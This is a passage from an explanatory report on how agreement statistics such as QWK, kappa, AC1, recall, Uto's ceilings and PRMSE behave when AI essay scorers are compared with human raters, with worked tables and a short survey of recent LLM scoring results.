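Doewes and colleagues also devised a prevalence index for scales with more than two scores, based on the average difference between the diagonal cells. It rose from 0.119 to 0.294 as they concentrated agreements at score 1. But swapping two diagonal cells leaves the index unchanged, so it doesn't show whether bunching has lowered or raised QWK. The researchers conclude that agreements concentrated in the middle of the scale lower QWK and those at the ends raise it. Their tables fit this pattern, but it doesn't always hold,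 since QWK also falls when nearly every essay gets the top score.

In the paper's most extreme example, two raters score 1,000 essays and both give a 9 to 995 of them. They differ on four of the other five, so exact agreement is 99.6% (the paper prints 99.8%), but QWK is about 0.49. The 995 identical scores add almost nothing to the variances, so QWK depends almost entirely on the other five essays. One of these got a 9 from one rater and a 6 from the other. If both had given it a 9, QWK would have been 0.61. Bunched scores therefore make QWK unstable as well as low, even in a large sample, if nearly all the essays get the same score.

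### Adding, averaging and merging scores

A developer can also change the spread of scores without changing the raters' original scores. Doewes and colleagues got a higher QWK on the first ASAP essay set by summing the two human scores instead of averaging them. Summing also gave a higher QWK on the other five sets they tried, with all three types of model. For the best type, the gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.07. On the third essay set, summing raised QWK from 0.675 to 0.702, again enough to cross the usual pass mark.

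They attribute the gain to the longer scale and note that a developer who wants a high QWK can always choose the sum. But a longer scale cannot raise QWK by itself. Doubling every human and AI score quadruples both the mean squared difference and the denominator, so QWK stays the same. The sum of two scores is twice their average, so the two should give the same QWK if neither is rounded.

The summed and averaged scales differ because of rounding. If the raters give an essay a 3 and a 4, the sum is 7, but the average of 3.5 has to be rounded to 3 or 4. A model's prediction of 3.4 on the averaged scale becomes 3, whereas the equivalent prediction of 6.8 on the summed scale becomes 7. Rounding to whole points on the averaged scale therefore adds more noise to both the human and model scores and changes their spread. On this reading, summing avoids a loss in QWK from rounding more than it inflates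 QWK.

Doewes and colleagues suggest linear weighted kappa, with its own pass mark, as a steadier alternative. It changed less than QWK on most essay sets, but on the third set it fell from 0.589 with the average to 0.543 with the sum, a bigger change than the rise in QWK.

Merging score levels also changes the spread of scores. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Holistic Scores*, reduced a six-point scale to three levels (weak, fair and strong), partly because they think six-point distinctions are of limited value to students. For one of their models, they also tuned the cut-offs between levels to maximise QWK. This may suit classroom feedback, but the resulting agreement figures are not comparable with those from a six-point scale. If the developer in Table B merged scores 0 and 1 into "fail" and scores 2 and 3 into "pass", exact agreement would rise from 66.5% to 82.5%,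 while QWK would fall from 0.57 to 0.56.

### The case for kappa

High agreement can also mislead, not just kappa and QWK. It can be nearly worthless when scores are bunched together, and kappa is designed to reveal this.

Opinions differ on which statistic misleads, as two teaching examples with almost the same table show. Gwet describes two raters who look for a trait in 125 people. They agree that 118 people have it and disagree about the other seven, so agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet regards this as the opposite of what intuition suggests. UCSF's teaching text *Reliability and measurement error* describes two radiologists who each call five of 200 X-rays abnormal, with no X-ray in common. They agree on 95% of the X-rays, but their agreement is useless if the job is to find abnormal ones. In this example the raw agreement misleads, and a kappa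 of about −0.03 is a reasonable summary.

Bunched scores also raise the lowest agreement two raters can have. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, point out that two raters who each pass 90% of answers can disagree on at most 20%, so they must agree on at least 80%. The 90% agreement in the opening example is therefore only halfway between the lowest possible agreement and perfect agreement. If each rater passed half the answers, the lowest possible agreement would be 0%.

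Table B has the same problem. A program that gave every essay a 1 would match the human rater on 130 of the 200 essays, or 65%, while the AI scorer matches on 66.5%. In Table A, the same program would match on only 40%. The QWK of 0.57 is arguably a better summary of Table B than exact agreement, because most of the matches required no ability to tell one essay from another.

In an example from *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, two raters agree on 20 of 30 cases, 17 of them on the middle of three possible scores, and QWK is exactly 0. The paper presents this as a failure of QWK, but the zero is defensible because the cases one rater scored lowest and those that rater scored highest received identical sets of scores from the other. The raters agreed about which cases were average, but their scores give no evidence that they could tell the worst from the best.

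de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, offer a useful way to settle the argument. They distinguish agreement, which concerns the size of the errors, from reliability, which compares the errors with the differences between the people measured. A scale that is off by half a kilogram is good enough for weighing adults, who may differ by 50 kilograms, but not for newborn babies, who differ by perhaps three or four. They argue that kappa is a measure of reliability that people have mistaken for a measure of agreement.

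The better measure depends on the decision. A student who wants to know whether a human rater would have given the same score needs an agreement figure, and it doesn't matter how similar the other students' essays are. A university that uses the scores to choose between applicants needs to know whether the scorer can tell them apart, so kappa or QWK on a similar group of applicants is more relevant. We can't conclude from either measure that the scorer in Table B makes more errors than the one in Table A.

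### Statistics that resist bunching

Several statistics stay high when scores bunch, and each has a cost. The simplest is the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa of Byrt and colleagues. For two categories, it is twice the observed agreement minus 1:

adjusted kappa = 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80

The result is 0.80 for both the even and the lopsided classes, because the formula always sets chance agreement at 50%. On a scale with more than two scores, an equivalent formula given by Gwet sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of scores. For both Table A and Table B, this gives (0.665 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.55. The adjusted kappa therefore only rescales exact agreement, and it adds no information for a reader who already has that figure.

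Cohen's kappa treats every rating as a possible guess. For AC1, Gwet assumes instead that raters guess on only some answers, as if flipping a coin, and are certain of the rest. Nobody can observe how often they guess, so Gwet infers it from the results. An even split between pass and fail counts as a sign of guessing, and a lopsided split counts as a sign of certainty. If *p* is the average pass rate of the two raters:

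chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88

When scores are spread evenly across the classes, kappa and AC1 are both 0.80. As the scores bunch together, kappa falls to 0.44 and AC1 rises to 0.88.

Vach and Gerke object that 2 × p × (1 − p) is the chance that two independent raters *disagree*, so it is odd to subtract it from their agreement. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. If they disagree as often as their pass rates allow, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is still 0.76. Vach and Gerke accept that AC1 may have a role of its own, but they object to pressing researchers to use it in place of kappa, and they warn against giving it the verbal labels meant for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also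 cautions that readers cannot compare AC1 values with kappa values.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives a formula for using AC1 on longer scales. The next table applies it to Tables A and B, and to the program that gives every essay in Table B a 1. Raw weighted agreement, which *Exposía* reports, is not corrected for chance.

| | Table A | Table B | Every essay in Table B scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
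| Exact agreement | 66.5% | 66.5% | 65% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0 |
| QWK | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| AC1 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Raw weighted agreement | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AC1 rates the program that assigns scores without using the essays slightly above the AI scorer. AC2, Gwet's weighted version for ordered scores, correctly ranks the AI scorer higher when it uses squared differences, but only by 0.93 to 0.91. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised. It gives 0.88 for the lopsided pass/fail case. For Table B, it also ranks the program higher, at 0.65 compared with 0.61 for the AI scorer.

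These measures solve the problem kappa's critics complain about, since none of them drops sharply when most answers get the same score. But a developer could use any of them to make an AI scorer look good on answers that barely test it. A simple precaution is to publish the AI scorer's value alongside the value for a program that always gives the most common score.

Agreement statistics can look just as contradictory when both raters are human. For the *Exposía* data, two instructors scored each research proposal on 36 criteria and each peer review on 24, using scales of two or three points. On several criteria, more than 90% of the scores were the same. Raw weighted agreement averaged 0.79 for the proposals and 0.89 for the reviews, while Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.20 and 0.13. For the criteria on which reviewers could earn additional points, raw agreement was 0.98 and alpha was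 −0.01.

*Exposía* prefers raw agreement, which is reasonable for deciding whether a student's mark would change with a different instructor. It seldom would. But an alpha near zero suggests that when one instructor departed from the usual score, the other generally did not. A low alpha can also come from real disagreement. On the methodology criteria for the proposals, alpha was 0.18 and raw agreement was only 0.62, so the instructors often gave different scores. Low values of both figures point to real disagreement, while a low alpha with high raw agreement points to scores that hardly vary.

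### Agreement at each score level

A developer can report recall for each score instead of looking for a single statistic that stays informative when most scores are similar. Recall is the share of essays given a particular score by human raters that the AI scorer gave the same score.

Suppose one of the raters in the pass/fail case is an AI scorer. When 90% of answers pass, the scorer passes 170 of the 180 answers that the human passed, a recall of 94%, but fails only 10 of the 20 that the human failed, a recall of 50%. When passes and fails are equally common, both recalls are 90%. If a school uses the test to find students who need help, the 50% recall means that the scorer misses half of them. Neither the 90% agreement nor the kappa of 0.44 shows this directly.

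Recall also brings out a difference between Tables A and B that exact agreement hides.

| Human score | Recall in Table A | Recall in Table B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| 1 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 110 of 130 (85%) |
| 2 | 55 of 80 (69%) | 20 of 45 (44%) |
| 3 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |

The AI scorer in Table B does well on the most common score and poorly on the other three. The average of the four recalls, which counts each score equally, is 58% for Table A and 38% for Table B. A program that always gives a 1 averages 25%, because its recall is 100% for that score and 0% for the others. Unlike AC1, this average ranks the program clearly last.

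Recall also has limitations. It treats the human score as correct, which is hard to justify when the score comes from a single rater. It ignores the size of an error, so if the human gave an essay a 3, AI scores of 2 and 0 count as equally wrong. And a scorer can raise its recall for the top score just by giving that score more often. To catch this, a developer should also report how often the human rater agreed with each AI score. In Table B, the AI scorer gave six essays a 3, and the human agreed on only one of them.

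De Vet and colleagues recommend specific agreement, which combines the two directions and does not treat either rater as correct. For a given score, it is twice the number of answers that both raters gave that score, divided by the sum of each rater's total for that score. In their example, two doctors look for worsening joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays and agree on 38. The doctors' specific agreement is 89.2% for "progression" and 55.6% for "no progression", the rarer finding. For a score of 3 in Table B, specific agreement is 2 × 1 / (13 + 6), or about 11%.

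The hardest problem is the small number of rare scores. The 8% recall in Table B is based on only 13 essays, so the scorer's true recall for top essays could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 33%. Unless a developer deliberately collects more answers with rare scores, the estimates will be least certain for the students with the most unusual scores.

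## How much agreement is enough, given that human raters also make errors?

A developer who gets a QWK of 0.72 still has to decide whether that is good enough. Many compare it with thresholds from Williamson, Xi and Breyer's *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, which appeared in 2012. (The first author is David Williamson of ETS, not the Joanna Williamson who wrote the Ofqual working paper.) An AI scorer passes if:

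- its QWK or correlation with human scores is at least 0.70
- that figure is no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters (the shortfall is called "degradation")
- its SMD is between −0.15 and 0.15.

The 0.70 benchmark is based on the square of a correlation. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains that at a correlation of 0.70, the AI scorer accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores (0.70² = 0.49), and error accounts for the rest.

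The limit on degradation rules out a scorer that reaches 0.70 on a task where human raters agree with each other much more closely. If two human raters agree at 0.90, an AI scorer at 0.72 passes the 0.70 test but falls 0.18 short of the humans. The SMD limit rules out a scorer that ranks essays well but is too harsh or too lenient. In Table A, 0.15 standard deviations is about 0.12 points, so the AI scorer's total across the 200 essays could be about 24 points above or below the human total before it failed.

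Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for AI scores that complement human scores in high-stakes tests. The thresholds are now widely used, and the statistics behind them are standard. For example, the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* uses exact agreement, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and standardized mean difference (SMD).

Other researchers use the verbal labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. A kappa of up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) uses these labels instead of the 0.70 threshold for four middle-school science questions, because the stakes were low and the labels make finer distinctions. It calls the choice of a threshold for kappa "rather arbitrary".

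A QWK of 0.62 counts as "substantial" under the labels but fails the 2012 thresholds. The labels are descriptive and include no guidance on what to do about a given value. Neither the labels nor the 0.70 threshold adjusts for how many errors the human raters made on the task.

### How rater error distorts the tests

The degradation test takes human agreement into account, but it becomes easier to pass as the human raters get worse. If two raters agree at only 0.45, an AI scorer needs agreement of just 0.35 to pass. A programme could therefore make its AI scorer look better on this test by training its raters badly.

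The 0.70 threshold has the opposite problem. A good AI scorer can fall below it when the human raters are poor, because the raters' errors cause some of the disagreement.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, measured both effects with simulated data, where they knew every true score. They created 10,000 true scores on a 1–6 scale and 200 raters whose scores were the true scores plus random error. They divided the raters into four groups, with average correlations between pairs of raters of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. They also simulated 25 AI scorers, from very poor to nearly perfect.

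One good AI scorer's scores had a correlation of about 0.91 with the true scores. The same AI scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the average of two raters from the worst group, just under the usual threshold, and 0.86 with the average of two raters from the best group.

Degradation, which compares human-human agreement with AI-human agreement, didn't remove the effect of rater error. The AI scorer agreed with the human scores better than the humans agreed with each other, by about 0.05 with the best raters and 0.30 with the worst, so it looked best when the raters were least reliable. When Loukina and colleagues tested different AI scorers against different pairs of raters, as happens when research teams use different datasets, degradation ranked some nearly perfect scorers below mediocre ones.

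### The highest QWK a scorer could reach

A fairer threshold would depend on how reliable the human scores are. Uto derives two such benchmarks by treating each human score as a true score plus a random error. They are the QWK of a scorer that predicts true scores perfectly and the QWK of one that makes errors as large as a single human rater's. Both apply when developers compare the AI scores with the average of two human scores.

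Suppose each rater's scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.60 comes from true scores and 0.40 from error. Two raters share the true scores but not the errors, so their correlation is 0.60. Averaging their scores halves the error variance to 0.20, so the variance of the average is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. The reliability of the average is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

A perfect scorer's scores have a variance of 0.60, and their covariance with the human average is also 0.60, because only the true scores are common to both:

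correlation of a perfect scorer = 0.60 / √(0.60 × 0.80) = 0.87

A scorer as accurate as one human rater has the same covariance, but its own errors raise its variance to 1:

correlation of a human-like scorer = 0.60 / √(1 × 0.80) = 0.67

These simplify to general formulas:

**theoretical ceiling = √(reliability of the averaged score)**

**human-like ceiling = √(reliability of one rater × reliability of the averaged score)**

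True scores give the highest QWK as well as the highest correlation, provided the AI scores have the same mean and spread as the averaged human scores. A perfect scorer therefore has to stretch its scores slightly to reach a QWK of 0.87. If it reported the true scores unchanged, its QWK would be 0.86.

In this example, an AI scorer exactly as accurate as a trained human rater would get a QWK of 0.67 and fail the 0.70 test. To pass, it would have to be more accurate than the rater it might replace. The next table gives the ceilings for other levels of human agreement.

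| Correlation between two human raters | Reliability of their average | Theoretical ceiling | Human-like ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

A human-like scorer meets the 0.70 threshold only if the human raters correlate with each other at about 0.63 or more. When the raters correlate at 0.90, a human-like scorer would reach 0.92, so the 0.70 threshold is very lenient. The limit on degradation raises the minimum only to 0.80, which is still well below 0.92.

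The ceilings also depend on the spread of scores, which a fixed threshold does not account for. If the essays in the worked example were more alike, with a true-score variance of 0.30 instead of 0.60, the human-like ceiling would drop from 0.67 to 0.51, even though both raters were just as accurate as before.

The table also shows why human–human agreement is a poor target for an AI scorer. If two raters correlate at 0.60, an AI scorer that correlates at 0.63 with their average appears to outperform the humans. But a single human-like scorer would correlate at 0.67 with that average, because an average is easier to agree with than one rater's score. Researchers who compare AI–average agreement with human–human agreement can therefore conclude too soon that the AI scores as well as a human.

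### The ceilings on real essays

Uto estimated both ceilings for the eight ASAP essay sets and for ELLIPSE, a collection of English learners' essays scored separately on six traits, such as grammar and cohesion. He compared the ceilings with the results of a standard BERT-based scorer and with published results for a stronger model on each dataset (NPCR for ASAP and MTAA for ELLIPSE). The comparison with the stronger models is approximate because their developers prepared the data differently.

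| | Human–human QWK | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | BERT scorer | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, average of eight sets | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| ASAP set 2 (the library essays) | 0.814 | 0.855 | 0.947 | 0.698 | 0.750 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.629 | 0.697 | 0.879 | 0.723 | 0.779 |
| ELLIPSE, average of six traits | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.538 | 0.685 |

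The 2012 thresholds fail in opposite directions on the library essays and ELLIPSE. On the library essays, the stronger model passes both tests because its 0.750 is above 0.70 and within 0.10 of human–human agreement. However, it is 0.105 below the human-like ceiling, so replacing a human rater with this model would probably make scores less accurate. On ELLIPSE, the stronger model averages 0.685 and fails the 0.70 test, but it beats the human-like ceiling on all six traits.

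The BERT scorer beat human–human QWK on five of the eight ASAP sets but reached the human-like ceiling on only three. On ELLIPSE, it beat human–human QWK on five of the six traits but beat the human-like ceiling on none. A developer using human–human QWK as the target would have declared success far more often than the evidence supports.

None of the scorers reached the theoretical ceiling. On ELLIPSE, the stronger model is 0.13 below it on average, so a scorer can still improve even when human raters agree poorly. The human-like results show that a good scorer can exceed the "human-like ceiling", so it is not a true upper limit.

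### When raters make the same mistakes

The derivation relies on raters making independent errors. Two raters who trained together might both misunderstand part of the rubric and wrongly mark down the same essays. Their scores would agree on these essays, so the formula would count the shared mistake as true-score variance, and averaging their scores wouldn't remove it.

In the worked example, the covariance between the raters was 0.60. If 0.10 of this came from a shared misunderstanding, the variance of the true scores would be 0.50. A perfect scorer's correlation with the human average would then be √(0.50 / 0.80) = 0.79, but the formula would still give a ceiling of 0.87. Uto acknowledges that shared bias can make the real ceiling lower than the estimate. A scorer trained on these raters' scores might still exceed 0.79 by learning their mistake.

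The human-like ceiling also assumes that the AI scorer's errors are random, so it doesn't account for a scorer that marks down every essay of a certain type.

Uto's formulas need only two human scores per essay, so a developer can apply them to most public datasets. He doesn't provide confidence intervals for the ceilings, and he leaves open how well the approximation works on very skewed scores or very short scales.

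### PRMSE: comparing the AI scorer with true scores

Uto changes the target to allow for rater error. Researchers at ETS developed the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which instead removes rater error from the comparison. PRMSE estimates how much better the AI scorer predicts true scores than guessing the average true score for every essay would.

Let T be the true score, H the human score and M the AI score. If the rater's errors are random, they add the same amount to the mean squared difference whatever the AI scorer does:

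mean of (H − M)² = mean of (T − M)² + rater error variance

A developer can calculate the left-hand side from any cross-table. Essays with two human scores provide an estimate of the rater error variance, and subtracting it leaves the AI scorer's mean squared error against the true scores. Guessing the average would give a mean squared error equal to the variance of the true scores, so:

**PRMSE = 1 − mean of (T − M)² / variance of T**

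A perfect scorer gets 1, one that does no better than guessing the average gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative value.

Table A has only one human score per essay, so suppose that a second rater scored some of the essays and correlated with the first at 0.70. The true scores then account for 70% of the human variance of 0.650, or 0.455, and rater error accounts for the other 0.195. The mean squared difference was 0.335, so:

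mean of (T − M)² = 0.335 − 0.195 = 0.140

PRMSE = 1 − 0.140 / 0.455 = 0.69

The result depends heavily on how reliable the human raters are. The same cross-table would give a PRMSE of 0.81 if the raters had correlated with each other at 0.60, but 0.54 if they had correlated at 0.90, because rater error could then explain fewer of the 67 disagreements.

A school that wants to report PRMSE therefore needs a large double-scored sample. If only 50 essays had a second human score, an observed correlation of 0.70 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.82. The PRMSE for Table A could then be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.93, before allowing for other sampling error.

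### The three parts of PRMSE

As with QWK, splitting PRMSE into parts helps to diagnose a poor result. The AI scorer's mean squared error against the true scores has a part from the gap in averages, a part from the spread of the AI scores and a part that no adjustment can remove:

mean of (T − M)² = (mean M − mean T)² + (SD of M − r × SD of T)² + (1 − r²) × variance of T

Here *r* is the correlation between the AI scores and the true scores. Dividing by the variance of T and subtracting from 1 gives:

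**PRMSE = r² − (mean M − mean T)² / variance of T − (SD of M − r × SD of T)² / variance of T**

The correlation with true scores is the correlation with human scores divided by the square root of the human–human correlation. For Table A, it is 0.72 / √0.70 = 0.86, and the three parts are:

PRMSE = 0.742 − 0.003 − 0.047 = 0.69

The tiny middle figure reflects the AI scorer's slight harshness. The last figure is the penalty for AI scores that are too spread out. Their standard deviation is 0.73, but the best value for predicting true scores is 0.86 × 0.67 = 0.58, because uncertain predictions have a smaller squared error on average when they stay closer to the mean.

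A developer who maximises PRMSE (proportional reduction in mean squared error) will make score compression worse. The scorer will have a smaller average error, but it will give fewer students the top and bottom scores. QWK (quadratic weighted kappa) is higher when the scorer's spread matches that of the human scores. Whichever statistic it prefers, a school that uses the top score to select students should check recall at that score, which is the share of students given the top score by human raters who also get it from the scorer.

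PRMSE also doesn't solve the problem of bunched scores, although *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), which reports it alongside QWK for AI scorers in schools, lists robustness to the distribution of scores among PRMSE's advantages. If the raters in Table B make errors of the same size as those in Table A, the variance of the true scores falls from 0.455 to 0.263, and PRMSE falls from 0.69 to 0.47. QWK falls less, from 0.72 to 0.57. PRMSE falls because, although it adjusts for human error, it still measures the AI scorer's errors relative to the differences between essays.

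### What a low PRMSE does to students' results

A PRMSE of 0.70 means little to a teacher who wants to know how many students would get a different result. Casabianca and colleagues studied this question with an English test that American schools use to decide whether students need language support. They had human and AI scores for 11,532 test takers, 568 of whom also had a second human score.

The researchers chose one writing question, in which pupils describe a picture for 0, 1 or 2 points. The AI scorer was already excellent on this question, with a PRMSE of 0.986. The researchers then made its scores worse in three ways: they added random noise to weaken the correlation with true scores, raised the average, or widened the spread. After each change, they recalculated pupils' overall results for written language, using human scores for the other writing questions, and counted how many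 pupils stayed at the same performance level, out of four, as under human scoring.

On the full test of 32 questions, the damaged question was worth less than 5% of the points. Even the noisiest version left 96.8% of pupils at the same level, compared with 99.3% for the original AI scores. The next table gives the results for a shortened test of 16 questions, where the damaged question was worth 8.7% of the points.

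| Change to the AI scores | PRMSE | QWK | Pupils in the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 0.896 | 98.8% |
| Noise added | 0.882 | 0.843 | 98.6% |
| More noise | 0.788 | 0.791 | 97.6% |
| More noise | 0.701 | 0.737 | 96.7% |
| More noise | 0.603 | 0.672 | 95.8% |
| More noise | 0.528 | 0.617 | 90.5% |
| Most noise | 0.464 | 0.565 | 90.0% |
| Average raised | 0.661 | 0.783 | 92.2% |
| Spread widened | 0.678 | 0.851 | 98.7% |

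Among 11,532 pupils, the fall from 98.8% to 90.0% raises the number placed in a different level from about 140 to about 1,150. These differences all come from one two-point question. If an AI scorer marked every writing question, such errors could do more damage.

Most of the fall happens between PRMSEs of 0.603 and 0.528, where the share of pupils in the lowest level also drops from 36.5% to 30.3%. It looks as if a large group of pupils with the same total score crossed a level boundary together when the researchers recalculated the scale. The exact point at which results got worse therefore probably depends on where this test's boundaries lie, so it would be unwise to treat 0.60 as a general threshold.

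The last two rows show that similar PRMSEs can have very different consequences. Raising the average and widening the spread gave almost the same PRMSE, but raising the average put 7.8% of pupils in a different level, while widening the spread did so for only 1.3%. Raising the average also left QWK at 0.783, well above 0.70. Developers should therefore publish the three parts of PRMSE as well as the total.

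Casabianca and colleagues also mention another question on which the AI scorer had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. This suggests that an AI scorer can pass the usual tests and still predict true scores badly, but the figures are hard to reconcile. If the AI and human scores have the same average and spread, a QWK of 0.86 means that the mean squared difference is 28% of the human variance. Even if none of that difference came from rater error, PRMSE would be 0.72. If the spreads differ as much as a QWK of 0.86 allows, PRMSE could be as low as about 0.43, which is still well above 0.25.

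The two statistics can't both be right for the same set of scores, so the double-scored answers may have been unlike the rest. If so, the example illustrates the difficulty of estimating PRMSE as much as the weakness of QWK.

### How high should PRMSE be?

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) gives the most detailed guidance, and Casabianca and colleagues refer readers to it. When agreement is above 0.95, AI scores are close enough to human scores to be interchangeable with them for most purposes. When it is below 0.70, a testing programme should generally not use AI scores without other evidence. Between those values, how much agreement is enough depends on how much the case for the AI scorer relies on agreement with humans, how the programme uses the scores, and how much harm a bad score could do.

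Two worked cases show how much judgement goes into choosing a threshold. In one, a high-stakes writing test averages the AI score with a human score. The AI scorer uses well-understood features of writing and the programme has years of experience with it, so ETS suggests that a threshold of 0.75 would be acceptable. In the other, the AI scorer is a complex, hard-to-interpret model, and it provides the only score for each written answer. The test has many questions and limited consequences, but the programme set the threshold at 0.80. The lower-stakes test has the higher threshold because there was less other evidence to support its scorer.

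ETS advises everyone involved to agree on the threshold before the evaluation, so nobody can adjust it to fit the result. It also warns that scorers trained on human ratings are nearly always too inaccurate to use when the QWK between the human raters is below 0.60. PRMSE can adjust for poor raters during testing, but it can't fix a scorer trained on too little reliable data.

The main argument for 0.70 is that programmes often require the same figure from human raters. A human–human correlation of 0.70 means that each rater's squared correlation with the true scores is 0.70, so ETS reasons that an AI scorer should meet the same standard. It adds that human errors are usually random, whereas an AI scorer's errors may be related to other characteristics of the student. An AI scorer that can't meet the minimum for humans even in the best case shouldn't pass.

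But this argument applies to the squared correlation, not to PRMSE. If a rater's reliability is 0.70, the error variance is 0.30 and the true-score variance is 0.70, so the rater's own PRMSE is 1 − 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.57. This is 0.13 lower than the squared correlation because random errors make human scores too spread out to be the best predictions. A human rater would need a reliability of about 0.77 to reach a PRMSE of 0.70.

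ETS recommends the squared correlation instead of PRMSE when the average and spread of the AI scores don't matter, for instance because the programme will rescale them. The simplest way to check whether an AI scorer is as good as a human is to calculate a second human rater's PRMSE in the same way and compare the two.

Uto's ceilings and PRMSE can lead to different decisions. If human raters correlate at only 0.60, an AI scorer that reaches the human-like ceiling is as accurate as a human, but its PRMSE could be as low as 0.33. A school that currently relies on one such rater loses no accuracy on average by switching to the AI scorer. But a university that uses a single essay to choose between applicants has good reason to reject both the human rater and the AI scorer.

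### When developers know who scored each essay

All these methods treat rater error as random noise, but some of it is predictable. One rater may be consistently harsh, and another may become more lenient as the day goes on. If the data include a code for each rater, developers can separate these patterns from the rest of the error.

Many-facet Rasch models do this by estimating each rater's severity at the same time as each student's ability and each task's difficulty. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formula, which compares the probability of a score with the probability of the score one point below it:

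log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − threshold for score k

Suppose a student is equally likely to get a 3 or a 2 on a task from a rater of average severity (0), so the right-hand side is 0. With a more severe rater (1), the right-hand side becomes −1, and the chance of a 3 rather than a 2 falls from 50% to 27%. With a more lenient rater (−1), that chance rises to 73%. Once the model has estimated the severities, a programme can adjust students' results for how severe their raters were. This works only if the raters have enough essays or tasks in common to link their scores.

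Researchers can add the AI scorer as one more rater in a statistical model of rater severity and consistency. They can then tell whether the scorer is consistently harsh, which a programme can correct, or unpredictable. They can also check whether its severity falls within the normal range for human raters, which matters more than how far it is from any one rater's.

Recent studies of language models use this approach, often outside education. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used human ratings of hate speech to build a scale, then placed language models on it. All the models flagged content more readily than the median human rater, and models from the same company could differ widely. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted separate models to human and AI ratings of summaries, with an extra term for how hard it is to score well on each quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026)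 audits essay scoring for severity and for the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay affects the scores for separate qualities. The hate-speech results don't show whether the same models would be harsh or lenient on essays, but they suggest that a school should recheck severity whenever it changes models.

Testing organisations also study their own systems. Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025), in *Operational validation evidence for the LANGUAGECERT automated writing scoring system*, report that only about 1.5% of scores on each task differed enough to breach the organisation's quality threshold, well below the usual rate for two human raters. This is encouraging, but the rate depends on how large a difference the threshold allows.

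Generalisability theory asks how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, rather than how severe each rater is. This helps a programme decide where to spend its money. Suppose students write one essay each, and one rater scores it. An analysis splits the variance of the scores as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| General writing ability | 0.40 |
| How well the topic suits each student | 0.25 |
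| Rater severity | 0.05 |
| Other error | 0.30 |

General writing ability accounts for 40% of the variance. Adding a second rater for the same essay would halve the last two rows and raise the figure to 0.40 / 0.825, or 48%. Adding a second essay on another topic, scored by a different rater, would also halve the topic effect and raise the figure to 57%. Scoring the single essay perfectly would remove the last two rows but raise the figure only to 62%.

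An AI scorer could do more good by making it affordable to set and score several essays than by matching human raters more closely on one. Agreement statistics don't measure this benefit because they compare two scores for the same essay.

Uto notes that public datasets often lack the rater codes these models need. It is unclear from the ASAP documentation whether the same two people scored every essay. In ELLIPSE, two raters drawn at random from a pool of 26 scored each essay. A school that plans its own trial can avoid the problem with almost no extra work by recording who scored each essay.

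Even with this information, the models can only compare raters with one another, so they can't detect a preference that every rater shares, such as one for long essays. An AI scorer with the same preference will appear to have no problem.

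## How closely do current AI scorers agree with human raters?

In a November 2026 test on American school essays, the best language model agreed with human raters at a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of about 0.75, roughly the same as the agreement between two human raters. In a March 2026 test on British university assignments, three leading models had QWKs between 0.28 and 0.61. The school result rests on only 50 essays, and most published research covers much older models.

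### Two syntheses of earlier research

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Their QWKs range from 0.00, for GPT-4 on a local placement test, to 0.97. Most are above 0.30, but many are below the usual 0.70 threshold. Studies that reported correlations instead of QWKs found values from 0.05 to 0.91.

These figures are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-4 appears in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, while Claude appears in five and Gemini in three. Results also varied widely within studies. Lee and colleagues (2024), for example, got QWKs from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and dataset.

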